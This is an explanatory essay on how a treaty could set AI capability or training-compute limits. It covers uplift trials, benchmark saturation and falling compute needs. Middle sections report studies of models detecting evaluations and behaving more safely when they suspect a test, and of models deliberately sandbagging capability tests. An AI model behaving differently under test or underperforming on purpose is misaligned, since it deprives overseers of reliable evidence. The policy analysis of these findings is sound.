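The model's help reached the cut-off only in the radiological group, not in the biology group. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the limits after the company added safeguards and retested it.

They also checked whether experts rated at least 10% of the sampled conversations as equal to instruction from an experienced PhD-level teacher. In biology, experts gave 19% of the conversations that rating. On the same evidence, a treaty that banned "expert-level instruction for novices" would have covered this model, but one that banned "substantial help" would not.

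The rule for disagreement settles only disputes between graders of the same plan, so it would not help if the accusing government ran its own trial and got the opposite result. The criteria also don't specify how to draw out the model's best performance, so the outcome depends partly on what participants thought to ask.

### Tasks on a computer or in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 tested AI models from around mid-2025 and had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), biology novices attempted eight sets of questions and problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. One of the eight sets, the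 Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions written by virologists with PhDs, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the participants received no protocol. Four of the 77 who could use AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

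A tribunal would probably find that AI gives substantial help if it relied on the computer tasks, but not if it relied on the laboratory trial. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, which fits both results. The laboratory trial is closer to what a weapon maker must do, which is to produce working material as well as find correct answers. But so few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

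Both trials used models that are now well out of date, so they do not show what the best models of late 2026 can do. They also did not measure the harm itself, because no lawful experiment could have people make a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their study, where experts could only estimate whether a plan would work. Toxicity is easier to test, because an animal test directly measures the effect in the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition.

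### How much help is "substantial"?

AI companies have had to set capability limits for their own use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) compares the early 2025 wording of three company frameworks. Anthropic and Google set their CBRN limits by a model's ability to help non-experts obtain or make a weapon and use it. OpenAI used a series of levels, the lowest being easier access to public information and the highest being planning and carrying out an entire attack without human intervention. These descriptions make it fairly clear what the companies feared, but two careful testers could apply them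 differently. Gupta and colleagues also note that company frameworks differ substantially in how they turn limits into tests.

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose treating a model as an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success, or the accuracy of an attack plan, by at least 25 percentage points. For other kinds of score, they set the limit at half the gap between a novice and an expert, as long as that is at least 10 points.

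The Berkeley team calls this level "substantial". Anthropic had used the phrase "substantial lowering of barriers" for a much higher level, at which a non-expert performs as well as an expert. Suppose novices score 20% on a test and experts score 80%. Help that raises novices to 50% is substantial under the Berkeley proposal, but Anthropic's usage requires 80%. If a treaty used the word without a number, its parties could disagree about which level it meant.

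Even numerical results can be disputed. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at one laboratory task, keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The 13.5-point difference was not statistically significant, but among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was 17.2 points and was significant.

Under a rule that required a significant difference of at least 10 points, the models' legality would depend on whether the judges counted people who dropped out. Under the Berkeley limit of 25 points, the models would be legal either way. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance so that they could not choose it after the fact, and a treaty would also have to set its measure in advance.

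### A test only sets a minimum

A model that completes a task has the ability to do it, but a failure may mean that the testers prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools. A capability test therefore gives a lower bound on a model's ability, so a tribunal could be more confident in finding a model dangerous than in finding it safe.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who had AI models to help them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that helped run the laboratory trial, notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. It adds that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that when models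 use tools and memory and work on long tasks, their test results may depend substantially on how testers set them up.

A treaty that had to hold for several years would need skilled testers to push the model as far as they could, perhaps with some post-training. Because the clause is about help to a novice, one could argue for testing ordinary novices, with all their bad habits, and ignoring the fact that the model does better alone. Those results would go out of date, because next year's novices will have had more practice and better tools for using the same weights. Using skilled testers would, however, ban some models before many novices could misuse them.

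### Models that recognize a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI models can tell a test from ordinary use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked 12 models to identify the tests. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest within that family. Results depended heavily on how the question was worded, and a wording that worked well for one model could be almost useless with another.

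Raman and colleagues had proposed a provisional limit of 60%. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it could tell a test from real use at least that often, unless there was strong evidence that it was aligned. A model with a score of 0.76 can correctly sort an equal mix of tests and real use at least 65% of the time, if the tester picks the best cut-off. All 12 models would therefore have exceeded the limit on this test.

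A model that can recognize a test does not necessarily act on it, but *SayDo* (2026) reports that three models with published weights behaved unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect one. The models controlled robots in a simulation. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others.

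But this is only a correlation, and *SayDo* reports no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the correct response to the test might be to refuse, but then did what the operator had asked. The testing organization Apollo Research was more worried about Claude 4.6. According to the Singapore Consensus, the model commented so much on possibly being tested that Apollo concluded the test results could not be reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

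Those findings concern how models behave, whereas a capability limit depends on what they can do. A model might score below its real ability, either of its own accord or because its developer trained it to. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on tests, and another team tried to identify those. The second team classified one of the five correctly at first and two after it got permission to train the models, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

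However, a small amount of extra training brought out the full ability of every model that had been holding back. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not held back, which made it harder to tell the two groups apart. That would hardly matter to a tribunal that only wanted to know what a model can do. But the tribunal's experts would need permission to train the disputed model, and a developer may be reluctant to give a rival state's inspectors that much access.

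### Trials that take longer than a release

A capability test can't be run until the model exists, and better tests tend to take longer. According to METR, the laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Companies typically plan to release a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it.

Medical researchers have a similar problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomized trial tested a model that was 21 months old when the trial appeared. For preprints, which researchers post before peer review, the median was three months. The most careful evidence therefore tends to be about models that people have already replaced.

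How much the delay matters depends on what the treaty bans. If it bans release, a government can hold a model back until the results arrive, although the developer will lose money. If the treaty bans having the model, the developer has already broken it by the time the trial begins.

METR proposes that companies keep using quick tests for each release, while researchers run a large trial every six months to check whether the quick tests are reliable. It would accept a few months of somewhat higher risk between trials, because a company can tighten a model's safeguards later. As METR recognizes, this does not work for an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights.

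### How benchmarks age

Quick tests avoid the delay but soon go out of date. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard questions from many disciplines. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in the paper *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The later score allowed the use of tools, so the comparison is not exact, but the benchmark became mostly solvable in less than two years.

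Most benchmarks last only months or years before they saturate, according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A saturated benchmark can no longer separate the best models, because they all score near the maximum. Ho and colleagues describe the pattern with a formula:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate C at 1.77 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 2.65 for GPT-5, from 2025. If a is 4, a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 separates them clearly, with GPT-4o scoring about 15% and GPT-5 about 86%. Both score more than 99.9% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0.

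A test that models have saturated could still provide a legal cut-off if governments knew the score at which models became dangerous. If that score were 60%, a model that scored 60% in 2035 would be dangerous too. But nobody has tied a benchmark score to danger in this way. METR describes a more modest use of benchmarks, which is to help companies rule out risks as long as models do worse than experts. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, so a test of that kind could no longer rule out much risk. The laboratory trial later showed that such a test could not prove danger either.

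Old test questions also leak. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early because a few participants had found some of its questions online. Published questions may end up in an AI model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

The formula could allow a treaty to replace an old benchmark without changing the legal limit. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to put both on one scale. A treaty could set its limit on that scale, and experts could work out the equivalent score on each new benchmark. However, the method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that used images. A model could similarly be unusually good at virology but fall below a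 limit on general capability.

### A formula for the EU AI Act

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research service, suggests how regulators could do this. Its worked example expresses a model's result on each of four benchmarks as a number from 0 to 1, then takes a weighted sum of the results and subtracts 5.25 to get the model's score.

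| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Advanced science | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

A statistical method sets the weights by finding the combination of scores that varies most across more than 30 existing models. The cut-off comes from a reference model, which in the example is GPT-4o, with a score of 0.99. A model with 70% in general knowledge, 50% in science, 60% in mathematics and 90% in programming would score about 1.37 and count as having high-impact capabilities. If its science score dropped to 38%, its total would be about 0.97 and it would no longer count.

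This is far more precise than the company frameworks. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify how many times to run each benchmark and whether the model may be given worked examples first. To save work, they would let developers stop testing a weak model after the first benchmark.

However, the formula would eventually stop separating the best models, because perfect marks on all four tests give a score of only 4.90. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausible that the best models had already saturated HumanEval by May 2025. They recommend that regulators review the benchmarks, cut-off and procedures every six months.

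The cut-off would generally rise at these reviews, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model could therefore lose its status without changing. That may be reasonable for a law that gives extra duties to the leading developers, but it would be strange in a ban, because a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models appear. The formula also does not measure that kind of danger, and Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities.

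### Margins, repeat tests and outside testers

Supporters of capability limits have answers to several of these problems. Because a test can miss abilities, Raman and colleagues would set the limit well below the level they fear, which is why they chose half the distance to an expert. They consider a safety margin especially important for models whose weights a developer intends to publish. They also suggest that developers look at the upper end of a study's margin of error as well as its average.

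The laboratory trial's average result was slightly negative, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval would mean that novices finished the core tasks 2.62 times as often with AI. Since 6.6% finished without AI, about 17% would finish with it, an increase of almost 11 percentage points. By this rough calculation, the trial could rule out an increase of 25 points but not one of 10. A government that wanted a limit of 10 points would need a larger trial or would have to treat the models as if they had failed.

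A wide margin bans more harmless models. It also does little about models that recognize they are being tested and underperform, because nobody knows how far below their real ability they might score.

Repeated testing helps account for new tools and better prompts, since testers can use them as they become available. A model that was legal in January could then be illegal in July, even though its weights had not changed. That may be the right result, but it would be hard on a company that had already sold the model to thousands of customers, and the ban would be impossible to enforce fully if people had downloaded the model.

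Outside testers would reduce the temptation for a company to choose tests that its own models pass. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51 and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the limits. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that when the regulator and the developer disagree, the regulator's score should prevail if the regulator gets substantially better results with the same methods. This rule suits a test that establishes a minimum for a model's capability, because the higher of two honest scores is usually closer to the truth.

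The rule is harder to apply between rival governments, since each might accuse the other's laboratory of inventing its results. Nuclear laboratories deal with part of this problem by calibrating their instruments with certified materials. AI testers could similarly start by testing a reference model that everyone has. A laboratory that got the agreed score would show that its procedure worked, although its staff might still be better or worse than another laboratory's at getting results from an unfamiliar model.

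A treaty could also put the burden of proof on the developer. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Extra safeguards are a tolerable response to uncertain results, but a ban on every model that its developer could not prove harmless would leave few capable models legal, because failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that it is absent.

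## Why does the compute a capability needs keep falling?

Testers can't run a capability test until a model exists, so most treaty drafts limit training compute instead. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for the smallest training run that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, after correcting for lucky guesses. Among major developers, that run shrank by a factor of 50, from about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2023 to about 2.5 × 10^21 in models released by March 2025. A limit of 10^23 FLOP would have covered the earlier model and missed the later one, although the later one scored slightly higher.

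### The function F(C, t)

Let F(C, t) be the least training compute that reaches capability C with the methods known at time t. Suppose developers know three ways to reach a certain test score, which take 5, 8 and 20 units of compute. F is then 5. If somebody discovers a fourth method that takes 2 units, F drops to 2. If the new method takes 30 units, nobody has to use it and F stays at 5. In symbols:

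F(C, t) = the minimum of K(m, C) over all methods m in M(t)

M(t) is the set of methods known at time t, K(m, C) is the compute that method m needs to reach capability C, and F is the smallest K(m, C) among the methods in M(t). As long as nobody forgets old methods, M(t) can only grow, and adding a method can never raise F. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of F, so efficiency doubles when F halves.

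The value of F depends on whose methods are considered. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient with compute as others. A treaty's experts can estimate F only from the methods they know about. If a company keeps a better method secret, the true value is lower than their estimate.

The count also has to include the compute used to train any existing model that the new one learns from. Otherwise a developer could copy a finished model's weights and report that the capability took no compute. Published figures often leave this compute out. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, their estimate of the fall in compute needed for the 15% score rose from 50-fold to nearly 8,000-fold. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) warns that such estimates usually count only the small model's own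 training, even if a much larger model produced its training data.

Nobody knows a useful lower bound for F. Physicists can calculate a critical mass from measured constants, but no comparable theory gives the number of operations a capability requires. Improvements to some parts of training have ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues note that a program running at 50% efficiency on its chip can improve by a factor of two at most, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) notes that developers cannot store a number in less than one bit. These ceilings limit how quickly and cheaply a chip can work, but F is the number of operations needed. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, suspects that very large gains at a fixed amount of compute would be hard to find, since researchers would probably have found them already, but cannot rule them out in theory.

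### Where the savings come from

Some of the reduction comes from new architectures. Before 2017 many leading language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Google researchers then introduced the Transformer, which can compare each token directly with the others in the passage. A later change, mixture of experts, lets a model use only some of its weights for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of about two.

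Developers can also save compute by dividing it better between model size and data. A fixed budget can pay for a large model that reads little text or a smaller one that reads more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, concluded that size and data should grow about equally. The formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give these results for a budget of 10^23 FLOP:

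| Rule | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | 222 billion | 75 billion |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 15 billion | 1.1 trillion |

By the same formulas, a developer who followed the Chinchilla rule could match the first model with about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, around a seventh of the budget, without a new architecture or better text. But at 10^20 FLOP the rule saves a factor of only about 1.2, which may help explain why the mistake lasted two years.

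Better data is a third reason. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel and Han combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, researchers selected pages using a program they had trained to predict which ones would improve a model.

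Patel and Han's figure for both changes together works out at about 15, well below the 44 or so that simply multiplying the separate factors, 12 and 3.7, would give. They also suspect that careful data selection helps large models less, because large models have spare capacity for mediocre text and do worse if they reread a small, excellent collection dozens of times. There is also a limit to how much curation can improve a fixed stock of text.

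The last group of reductions in compute comes from training methods. Researchers have improved the procedure that adjusts the weights, and they have learned to train small models on the output of larger ones, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability, but someone has to train the larger model first.

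Post-training can make a model much more capable with little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while fine-tuning in 2024 usually took only about 1% of the compute used in the first training stage. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, at roughly a factor of ten on science and mathematics benchmarks. Part of that gain comes from shifting computation from training to use, since these models compute more each time they answer.

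### Most of the gain came from two changes

To find out which changes had mattered most, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Most of the changes had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so going from an LSTM to a modern Transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

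That was at a low level of performance. The team then trained both architectures in a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, and found that the gap widened as the models improved. With ten times as much compute, the avoidable part of the loss fell by about 19% for the Transformers but only about 14% for the LSTMs. At a better score, an LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as a Transformer. Extending the trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, gives these estimates of the gains since 2012:

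| Change | Factor saved at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The gains multiply, so Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes account for 88% of the total. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, all the progress of the same period may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and other researchers had used hundreds of historical models to estimate a total reduction by a factor of 22,000, without separating small training runs from large ones.

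The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. Epoch AI objects that the team extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two trends were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the measurements at 10^16 FLOP were right. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, which was the larger factor in Patel and Han's results. The Gundlach team's finding that two changes account for most of the gains it measured is more certain, because it held in all these variations.

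Byrnes, who has no experience training language models but draws heavily on this research, points out that if developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing more, but trained larger models every year, the usual statistics would still have shown algorithms improving. This is because a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with scale. In terms of F, the switch lowered the compute needed at every level of capability at once, and by the largest factor at the highest levels. In later years, developers would only have been reaching the levels where that reduction was greatest.

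The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether efficiency appears to grow. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models whose efficiency appears to rise exponentially when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

How far the compute falls also depends on the capability. In the period Mertens and colleagues studied, improvements shared across the field reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 on MMLU-Pro and 11 on a test of hard mathematics. Ho and colleagues thought the compute needed might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but had too little data to check. An efficiency figure therefore means little without the capability, the scale and the older method used for comparison.

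Gundlach and colleagues think a treaty limit on compute might also slow the fall in F. If the best ideas show their value only in large runs, researchers confined to small ones would gain less from them and might not notice them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the same results may have arisen because researchers expected their computing budgets to keep growing, and so found methods that suit large runs. Under a lasting limit, researchers might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Neither team has evidence from a world with such a limit, so a treaty's drafters could not count on the slowdown.

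### The comparison with uranium enrichment

Enriching uranium also takes an amount of work that people can count. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and waste with less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) gives the formula:

separative work = product × V(product) + waste × V(waste) − feed × V(feed)

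V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The first line multiplies the mass of each stream in kilograms by the value of V at its enrichment, x, written as a fraction. Take 1 kg of ordinary reactor fuel at 5%, made from natural uranium at 0.711% with waste at 0.25%. It requires about 10.3 kg of feed and leaves 9.3 kg of waste, so the formula gives:

(1 × 2.65) + (9.3 × 5.96) − (10.3 × 4.87) ≈ 7.9 SWU

World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives the same figure. The operator can choose to reduce the waste level to 0.20%, which raises the work to 8.9 SWU and saves about a kilogram of natural uranium. But the formula has no term for the machinery, so for a given amount of product and the same three enrichment levels, the work required is the same in any year.

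Better machinery lowers the cost of each unit. Older plants that pushed uranium gas through porous barriers used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, and modern centrifuges use about 50. The energy needed to enrich a kilogram of this fuel has therefore dropped from about 19,800 kilowatt-hours to about 400, but the task is still 7.9 SWU. (MIT's note calls the unit useful for "many" enrichment technologies, so it may be a poorer guide to the cost of others.)

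Training has the same basic equation, in which total cost is the price of a unit of work multiplied by the number of units:

| | Enrichment | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 1 kg of fuel at 5%, with waste at 0.25% | A model with capability C |
| Cost of one unit of work | Falls with better centrifuges | Falls with better chips |
| Units of work needed | Fixed at 7.9 SWU | F(C, t), which falls with better methods |

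Enrichment has no counterpart to the fall in the number of units.

Byrnes tries to separate the two effects for one small model. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper chips and better use of them account for a factor of 15, and better algorithms and data for a factor of 40. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a much larger gain to algorithms, a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss. The two figures are not directly comparable, partly because programmers can also cut training time by making better use of a chip, without reducing the number of operations.

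If Byrnes is roughly right, the factor of 40 means a developer could reach the same capability with one fortieth of the FLOP, perhaps without crossing the treaty's threshold. The factor of 15 makes a banned training run cheaper but doesn't change how many FLOP it takes.

The closest nuclear counterpart to this fall in compute is better weapon design, since a more skilled designer may need less material. The long dispute over the IAEA's significant quantities stems from that possibility, but physics limits how much the material can be reduced.

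Falling compute requirements also make inspections harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties. In one method it describes, a data center keeps records of what its chips have done, and inspectors check that the chip time left unexplained is too little for a banned training run. If training a dangerous model comes to need a tenth as much compute, inspectors can allow only a tenth as much unexplained chip time.

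## How fast does a compute threshold go out of date?

A limit on training compute weakens as developers learn to get more from the same number of operations. If efficiency triples each year, a given capability takes about a tenth as much compute after two years. If efficiency grows sixtyfold a year, the same drop takes less than seven months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites these two published rates as the ends of the range. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall between early 2023 and March 2025, equivalent to six- or sevenfold a year.

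### How researchers estimate the rate

The lower figure goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, the team behind Chinchilla, which predicts a model's loss from its size and training data:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. To allow for progress, the team treated a later model as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. Its effective size is N × e^(p × years) and its effective data is D × e^(q × years), counting from a reference year. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(p + q).

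In the best fit, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three. But the method wrongly assumes that all developers are equally good at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. A recalculation with updated data kept the central figure but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

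Anson Ho, who led that study, also led the 2025 work that put AI models and benchmarks on one scale. There, Ho and colleagues related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

In this formula, k sets how much capability rises with extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, ln(F) can therefore fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed for the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

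The weak point in this estimate is k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only 12 models. A low k means that extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain more of the progress and the estimated rate is higher. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a rate of about fourfold a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

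The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, first author on the MIRI draft treaty. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025, with compute figures from Epoch AI and capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The slope of each line gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed to reach that score fell.

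The yearly gain varies widely with the minimum score. It was 8.6-fold for models scoring at least 20, about 17-fold for those scoring at least 30, and almost 30,000-fold for those scoring at least 45. The median across all levels is 16-fold, and a weighted average on a logarithmic scale is 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

The high result at 45 comes from two models released about a week apart. Grok 3, which xAI trained with a huge amount of compute, was the first model in the data to reach that score. Anthropic then released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 but used far less compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody improved algorithms that much in a week. Leaving out the level of 45 lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25 but hardly changes the median. Scher instead tried removing Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model from the data, and still got 44. The median is the safer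 summary, and Scher expected a 20-fold change over the following year.

In the February 2026 Epoch AI article, Ho reviewed these estimates and guessed, rather than calculated, that the gain is about tenfold a year once post-training is included. Ho admits that this guess might change from one day to the next.

The most recent estimate is much lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. It comes from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which averages four earlier results. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running models, which was 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Price data suit the paper's question of whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own progress, but they don't measure training efficiency. The other half comes from the 2024 result, a similar one for image recognition, and the small part of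 the gains found by Gundlach and colleagues that does not depend on scale. Without the price data, the average would be about twofold.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | First stage of training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
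| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted average) | 2 to 200, around a personal estimate of 20 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, by judgment | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | A pool of training and running costs | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Different methods all point to rapid progress, and Ho doubts that this is a coincidence. But the estimates are not independent. Ho led or wrote three of them, Scher relied on Epoch AI's compute figures, and Tadepalli reused the 2024 result. A simpler comparison supports the lower half of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, and does substantially better on a test of general knowledge. Ho calculates a two- to fivefold yearly gain from this comparison.

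### Why the rates run from 3 to 60

The studies measure different kinds of progress. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training up to 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Later estimates also include some of the gains from post-training. Anthropic once informally estimated post-training gains at threefold a year, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by the threefold gain from pre-training gives ninefold, close to Ho's guess, although the two gains may overlap.

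Scher's figure is also for catching up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Followers have an advantage because they know the goal is possible, may learn how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's output. In the discussion below Scher's post, one critic objected that Grok and Llama, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with extra compute, are much easier to catch up with than GPT, Claude or Gemini. The critic wanted a separate figure for each group, but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

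A government that wants a treaty to keep an existing capability away from small groups should use the catch-up rate. The rate could be lower for capabilities that no model has yet reached, because developers would have no stronger model to copy. An effective ban would stop the supply of new larger models, but developers could still use many of those that predate the treaty to train smaller ones.

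Some of the spread is measurement error. Scher's method selects the model with the lowest compute at each level, so one figure that is too low can set the trend. An early version of the analysis estimated 200-fold a year because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. Companies also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and the index includes tasks that nobody was training for in 2023. Both make newer models look more efficient than they are. But the data lacks good compute figures for many of the leading companies' models, and the same critic expected this to bias the estimate downwards.

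The rate also depends on scale. For small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could explain gains of at most about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold in the 2024 study. A rate measured on the largest models may therefore be too high for a treaty that keeps all training runs below 10^24 FLOP.

Very high rates of efficiency gain are hard to believe over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model nearly a million times more efficient. Ho thinks the two models' algorithms are too similar to explain that, and suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain. Progress may also have sped up recently. A drafter could reasonably plan for a tenfold yearly gain and check that the treaty would still work if progress were faster, but nobody can justify writing a single rate into it as a fact.

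### What happens to a ban at 10^24 FLOP

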